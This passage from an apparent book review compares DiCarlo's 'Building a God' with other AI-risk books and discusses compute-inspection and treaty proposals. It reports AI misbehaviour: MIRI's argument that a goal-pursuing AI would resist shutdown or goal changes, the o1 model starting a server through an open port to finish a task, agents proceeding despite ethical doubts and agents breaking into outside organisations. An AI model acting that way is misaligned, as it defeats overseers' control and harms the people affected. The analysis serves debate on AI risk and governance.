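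The laboratories have done in detail what DiCarlo sketches. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles that it calls a constitution. In its original method, a model used the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and Anthropic then trained it on the improved answers. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Both companies had published versions before DiCarlo's book came out. These documents are far more specific than a golden rule, and each company decides what goes into its own. They have not settled what it takes for a model to act on its principles, as shown by the agents that questioned the ethics of what they were doing and did it anyway.

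The reviewer is mostly right but asks for something nobody has. Forlini notes that there is no known "silver-bullet solution" to misalignment. DiCarlo's alternative is political. If no one can guarantee that the machine will work as intended, he wants someone to have authority over the people building it.

### Uranium and chips

The publisher's description, which appears on NetGalley and elsewhere, presents the IAEA as a regulator of nuclear energy and, wrongly, of nuclear weapons. The agency sends inspectors to prevent states from secretly developing nuclear bombs and helps countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, according to *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the Wilson Center's page for Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022), a review of the same book, mentions the agency's investigations in Iran, Iraq and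 North Korea and its work on reactor accidents and food supplies.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does not govern the arsenals of countries that already have nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five states, including the United States and China, may keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect most countries but exempt the United States and China, the two that DiCarlo worries are racing each other.

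The International Atomic Energy Agency also cannot "pull the plug", as DiCarlo wants the body he proposes to do. Its strongest measure against a state that breaks the rules is to report it to the UN Security Council, where the five states recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have vetoes. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

DiCarlo's account of the nuclear precedent is imprecise in other ways. He told Jacobsen that the world got nuclear technology "under control" and credited mutually assured destruction, the threat that any attacker would be destroyed in return. Such deterrence doesn't depend on inspectors. In Santa Barbara he cited the Human Genome Project as another precedent for an international governing body, but that was a scientific collaboration to sequence human DNA.

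A better-informed version of the proposal would still have to address DiCarlo's own doubt about whether chips can be monitored the way uranium is. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and check that none is missing. Advanced chips are also physical objects that few companies can make, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. DiCarlo told his audience that the data centre in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres, more than Central Park.

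Inspectors who counted the chips could work out the most computing that a site could do. Suppose that it has 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The ceiling is

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ = 8.64 × 10²⁶ operations.

But a company could reach the same total by training a dangerous new model or by answering customers' questions for months. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to the company's records and software, and companies would worry about exposing their secrets.

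Finished models are even harder to track, because they are files that a thief can copy without anything going missing. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. Inspection therefore looks most useful before and during training, while the work still depends on a large data center. This would achieve much of what DiCarlo wants from registration, but it would do little about a model that had already got out.

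In late 2026 people were still calling for international control of this kind. Bengio had made the case to the Security Council, and Lifland and colleagues wanted an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The closest thing to the openness DiCarlo demanded was a voluntary scheme that OpenAI set out in September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. OpenAI investigates its own models under the scheme and publishes reports on its findings, though an outside inspector might have asked about the June incidents sooner.

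## How the book compares with other AI risk books of 2024 to 2026

Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the field of AI books crowded. *Building a God*'s competitors included five books published between November 2024 and June 2026. Three share DiCarlo's alarm: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *The Intelligence Explosion* by the filmmaker James Barrat, and *The God Test* by the journalist Robert Wright. *Genesis*, by the late US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and two former technology executives, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, mixes hope with worry. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the machines DiCarlo fears are a fantasy.

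Publishers Weekly reviewed all six books and was most favorable to two that disagree about the risk. It called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts everyone's death, a warning that "deserves to be reckoned with", and praised *The AI Con* (2025), which dismisses that prospect as hype, as a "scathing takedown". The others fared worse. The magazine said Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* "frightens more than it convinces", and its reviews of *The God Test* (2026) and *Genesis* (2024) used the phrases "intriguing but unconvincing" and "warmed-over", respectively. Each review is one short paragraph, and six different people may have written them, so they allow only a rough comparison.

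| Book | Is superintelligence coming? | What makes it dangerous? | What should be done? | What did Publishers Weekly's reviewer object to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Building a God* (January 2025) | Yes, perhaps within years | Nobody knows how to align, control or contain it | An international body with the power to inspect and punish | Scattered, too many quotations, no better alternatives |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Yes, unless governments stop it | Training gives it goals that nobody chose | A worldwide halt under a treaty | Few opposing views, some weak parables |
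| *The Intelligence Explosion* (September 2025) | It could follow quickly once AGI arrives | Its makers can't understand or control it | Oversight, regulation and transparency | Few alternative perspectives |
| *The God Test* (June 2026) | Something very big is near | Runaway AI, or a worldwide authoritarian state | International governance and less tribal thinking | Overly simple solutions |
| *Genesis* (November 2024) | Progress is unstoppable | AI weapons, and decisions nobody can explain | Develop AI in line with human moral convictions | Little evidence, vague advice |
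| *The AI Con* (May 2025) | No | Companies use AI to cheapen work, take data and watch people | Resist the hype | Close to a string of anecdotes |

### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on controlling superintelligence for two decades. Their claim is more conditional than their title suggests. They expect extinction if somebody builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", a phrase that MIRI's treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes from the book. Soares told the writer Yascha Mounk that everybody dying is the "most likely outcome".

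MIRI's own essay, *The Problem*, makes the case in five steps, beginning with the claim that AI won't stop at the human level. Like DiCarlo, MIRI brings up Go, but mainly to show how quickly AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, which took less than a year. MIRI adds that hardware is much faster than the brain, and that an AI that can improve its own design doesn't have to wait for evolution.

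MIRI then argues that a superintelligence will pursue goals stubbornly. Its example is Stockfish, the leading chess program, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. Any AI that can finish a long project despite surprises needs some of the same persistence. To such an AI, a person who wants to switch it off or change its goal is another obstacle. It doesn't need a survival instinct to resist, because it can't finish the job if it is off. This argument explains how an AI could disobey without being conscious, and it is more precise than anything in DiCarlo's interviews.

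Yudkowsky and Soares see an early sign of such persistence in OpenAI's o1 model, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Testers asked o1 to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems, but had mistakenly left one server off. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the task.

The argument depends mostly on the next step, that the AI's goals will be the wrong ones. A modern AI is trained by an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until the answers are good. Nobody writes in its goals, and engineers can't read the numbers to find out what they are. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, but it did so by giving them a taste for sugar, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Developers who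 reward an AI for pleasing people might likewise get one that pursues a different goal, which happened to coincide with pleasing people during training.

MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which means getting the AI to adopt the goal its developers chose. DiCarlo's favourite stories (the paperclip maker, the enchanted brooms, Rick's spaceship) are all about careless orders, which are failures of outer alignment. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near that kind of disaster, because they can't yet "make wishes" that a superintelligence would try to grant. If MIRI is right, developers would have to learn how to get an AI to adopt DiCarlo's golden rule before it mattered how the rule was interpreted.

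The fourth step is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill people, with no malice involved, because it could use their resources or because they might build a rival. To show why people would lose, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary humans. In one week they would get through

10,000 weeks ÷ 52 ≈ 192 years

of thinking. MIRI rounds this up to two hundred years of scientific progress per week, which is too generous, as the essay itself goes on to concede that experiments take time however fast the scientists think.

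The last step is the policy: nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done without killing everyone.

The weakest point in MIRI's argument is the comparison with evolution. MIRI admits that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, is "much less random than natural selection". Developers can also test a model and retrain it if they don't like what they find. MIRI replies that an AI may behave well in tests simply because it has no real chance of seizing power, so developers can learn little from good results about what it would do if it had one. This may be true, but then no amount of good behaviour in tests could count against the theory.

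For this reason, several reviewers wanted more evidence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes the book for a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also find the book short of evidence, but they are hardly neutral, since they begin by saying that critics accuse their own work of endangering the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is milder and treats the thesis as unproven. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls it "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

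### "Not quite so dire"

DiCarlo mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book in his Santa Barbara talk, soon after it came out. Bernstein paraphrases him as saying he is glad they are making their case, even if things are not quite so dire. DiCarlo's own risk estimate is lower, at 5 to 20% for harm to humankind in general, while MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't act aggressively and soon.

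In other ways he is closer to them than the remark suggests. In the same talk he expressed the fairly dire view that the best hope was a disaster that people survive and take as a warning. He also said he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, after which development sped up.

His argument for precaution doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk either. In its treaty proposal, MIRI asks how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. DiCarlo thinks 5% is too much, so he can't easily answer that they should let AI development continue while an agency monitors it. His reasoning leads roughly to the position of Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whose endorsement appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Shanahan doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction but thinks the book's proposals deserve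 serious consideration.

Yudkowsky and Soares have worked out their proposal in far more detail. The online supplement to their book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would have to report runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations in advance and hand over their training code, and the agency could order a pause. Smaller runs would need no permission. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. The book itself suggests a threshold of eight chips.

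The limits on chips and training work together. Each H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so an unmonitored cluster of 16, running flat out, would need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about two years, to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would get there in less than three hours. Inspectors could therefore leave small users alone and watch the large sites.

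This is DiCarlo's registration scheme with specific numbers, except that he wants developers to work openly, while the draft treaty keeps their reports confidential unless they break the rules. The treaty also addresses part of the veto problem that limits the IAEA. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the agency's 15-member council, but every seat would carry one vote and a majority could approve an inspection. The United States or China could still refuse to join. The draft compares the danger of a non-member building superintelligence with that of a "mass thermonuclear exchange" and would have other states treat it accordingly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they aren't policymakers and that many of their thresholds are guesses, but those guesses are specific enough for critics to correct, unlike DiCarlo's "too far too fast".

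### Barrat's warning

Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* is the closest of the five books to *Building a God*. It went on sale on September 16, 2025, the same day as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Barrat cites Irving John Good on machines that design better machines and Nick Bostrom on paperclips, as DiCarlo does. Both writers also like Arthur C. Clarke, whom Barrat had interviewed. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent species, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead.

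Barrat puts more stress on control that people have already lost. Companies have released systems whose answers they can't explain, and as the models grow, they pick up skills, such as translation, that nobody programmed. He also uses the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms bought and sold shares faster than people could follow. As a real event, it is a better example than a cartoon spaceship. But it involved no superintelligence, so it is evidence about fast automatic systems and only weak evidence about a machine that outthinks everyone.

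Barrat's remedy is surprisingly mild for someone who writes that he doesn't "think we're going to make it". He ends his summary by asking for strong oversight, regulation and transparency. DiCarlo is less pessimistic but wants a tougher remedy, a body that can punish companies and countries. Barrat is more careful than DiCarlo about whether superintelligence will arrive at all. Turing Post's *9 Books That Help You Understand AI*, which recommends Barrat's book and leaves out DiCarlo's, says that Barrat doesn't treat an intelligence explosion as inevitable.

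Kirkus Reviews was kinder than Publishers Weekly to both Barrat's *The Intelligence Explosion* and *Genesis*. Publishers Weekly's reviewer found Barrat's book short on other points of view, while Kirkus called it "gripping" and its plentiful notes a valuable resource. Publishers Weekly's reviewer dismissed *Genesis*, but Kirkus found "astute if often oddball insights" in it. There appears to be no Kirkus review of DiCarlo's book.

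### Wright's god and DiCarlo's

Robert Wright's title and closing question are both close to DiCarlo's. According to *Are We Building a God?*, Skeptic's notes for his appearance on Michael Shermer's podcast, Wright asks what kind of god people will build and whether they are mature enough to survive it. DiCarlo likewise told his Santa Barbara audience that "we have to grow up fast as a species". But DiCarlo spends more time on the rules the god should live by, while Wright, as his title implies, treats building it as a test of people.

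Wright bases his case on a three-billion-year history of life. He borrows the idea of the "noosphere", a network of thought that joins human minds through technology, from the priest and scientist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Scialabba (2026), reviewing the book for UnHerd, connects this with Wright's earlier work, in which he argued that evolution makes life more complex and so rewards creatures that cooperate. AI would then be the latest stage of this process, and humanity's next step would be global cooperation.

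Three of the books use evolution to make different points. DiCarlo uses giraffes to show how slow natural selection is. Yudkowsky and Soares use sucralose to show that selection can produce desires nobody would have predicted. Wright sees a direction in evolution, and thinks that training recreates in neural networks some of the mental tools that natural selection built into the brain. His reading is the most hopeful and the hardest to test. The United States and China may not cooperate in time, even though cooperation has often been beneficial in the past.

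Scialabba agrees with Wright that the case for some international governance of AI is a "no-brainer", but points out that so was the case for nuclear disarmament sixty years ago. The same objection applies to DiCarlo's oversight body and to Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, although the treaty at least specifies who would vote on what. Wright relies on people resisting their tribal instincts and on "cognitive empathy", the effort to understand how others see things. Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought Wright's book would disappoint readers who wanted concrete solutions, much as *Building a God* had disappointed its reviewer. Scialabba found Wright's book a little preachy and wanted more vivid doomsday scenarios.

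Wright also worries that AI could lead to a worldwide authoritarian state, run by power-hungry people or by AI itself. This ought to trouble DiCarlo more than it seems to, because an agency that could shut down any AI project on Earth would hold a lot of power, and DiCarlo says little in his interviews about who would keep it in check.

### A hopeful book and a scornful one

*Genesis* (2024), by Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, is the least useful comparison because its scope is so broad, covering politics, security, prosperity, science and strategy. Like DiCarlo, the three are confident that powerful AI is coming, and their book drew a similar objection. Library Journal's review finds no persuasive argument in *Genesis* for the claim that AI is an unstoppable force. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt also advise developing AI in keeping with humanity's "moral convictions" but leave open whose convictions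 those are, a question DiCarlo does ask.

Bender and Hanna disagree with DiCarlo from his first premise onwards. For them, AI "has always been more fantasy than reality", and the real harm comes from how companies use it now. In 2023, for instance, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over studios' plans to pay them a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the scripts needed so many changes that the results were effectively new. Their website for *The AI Con* says that "apocalyptic fears" help to keep the con going, as exaggerated promises do. On this view, DiCarlo helps to promote technology companies' products when he describes AI as a god.

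A warning can be good for business and still be correct. Bender and Hanna's doubts about what AI can do are also less plausible now that AI is speeding up AI research. MIRI's argument requires only a machine that keeps working towards a goal, so it doesn't depend on whether language models can intend to wage war on humanity, which Bender and Hanna deny. The agents that broke into outside organizations in 2026 did so whether or not they intended anything. Bender and Hanna's complaints about wages, data and surveillance don't depend on their views about AI's abilities or intent, and AI that works well may make those problems worse.

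### Who got the attention

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* received far more attention than the others. According to the publisher's listing, it was an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* both put it among the best books of 2025. Searches found only two reviews of *Building a God*.

Praise explains little of the difference in attention. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* calls the book "significantly less coherent" than its authors' earlier writing, and Transformer's review agrees that it should be a wake-up call but calls it "a chore to read". The subject doesn't explain the difference either, since Barrat published much the same warning on the same day and searches turned up far fewer reviews of his book.

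Yudkowsky and Soares already had a following before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. 80,000 Hours, an organization that shares many of their worries, credits them in *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) with doing more than almost anyone to make AI safety a recognized field. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, wrote a post passing on their request that people who planned to buy the book order it early, to improve its chances of making the bestseller lists. They also had endorsements from Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo, while DiCarlo was still hoping for one from Keanu Reeves.

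The title probably helped as well. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that when a book's central claim is that everyone will die, "the only question that matters" is whether the claim is correct. DiCarlo's claim is easier to agree with and to put off dealing with, and the trade reviewer spent much of the review on his tangents into ethics and logic.

### What DiCarlo adds and what he leaves out

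None of the other authors seems to teach readers how to reason, as DiCarlo does in the chapter that Publishers Weekly's reviewer wanted him to cut short. Wright comes closest because he also wants people to notice their own biases, but he asks for a change of attitude more than he teaches a method. DiCarlo also includes ethical theory and a glossary.

DiCarlo's ABC would help someone reading Yudkowsky and Soares. Under A, for argument, the reader would ask whether the sucralose example applies to software. Under B, for biases, they might notice that MIRI has spent twenty years on this danger and that some of its critics earn their living from AI. Under C, for context, they would find the condition about current techniques, which their title leaves out.

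DiCarlo offers no argument of his own that is specific enough to attack in this way. He can say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but MIRI gives a reason why today's methods would fail, and critics can check it against what AI systems do. He asks for an authority that could stop a dangerous project, while the draft treaty specifies how many chips would attract an inspector's attention.
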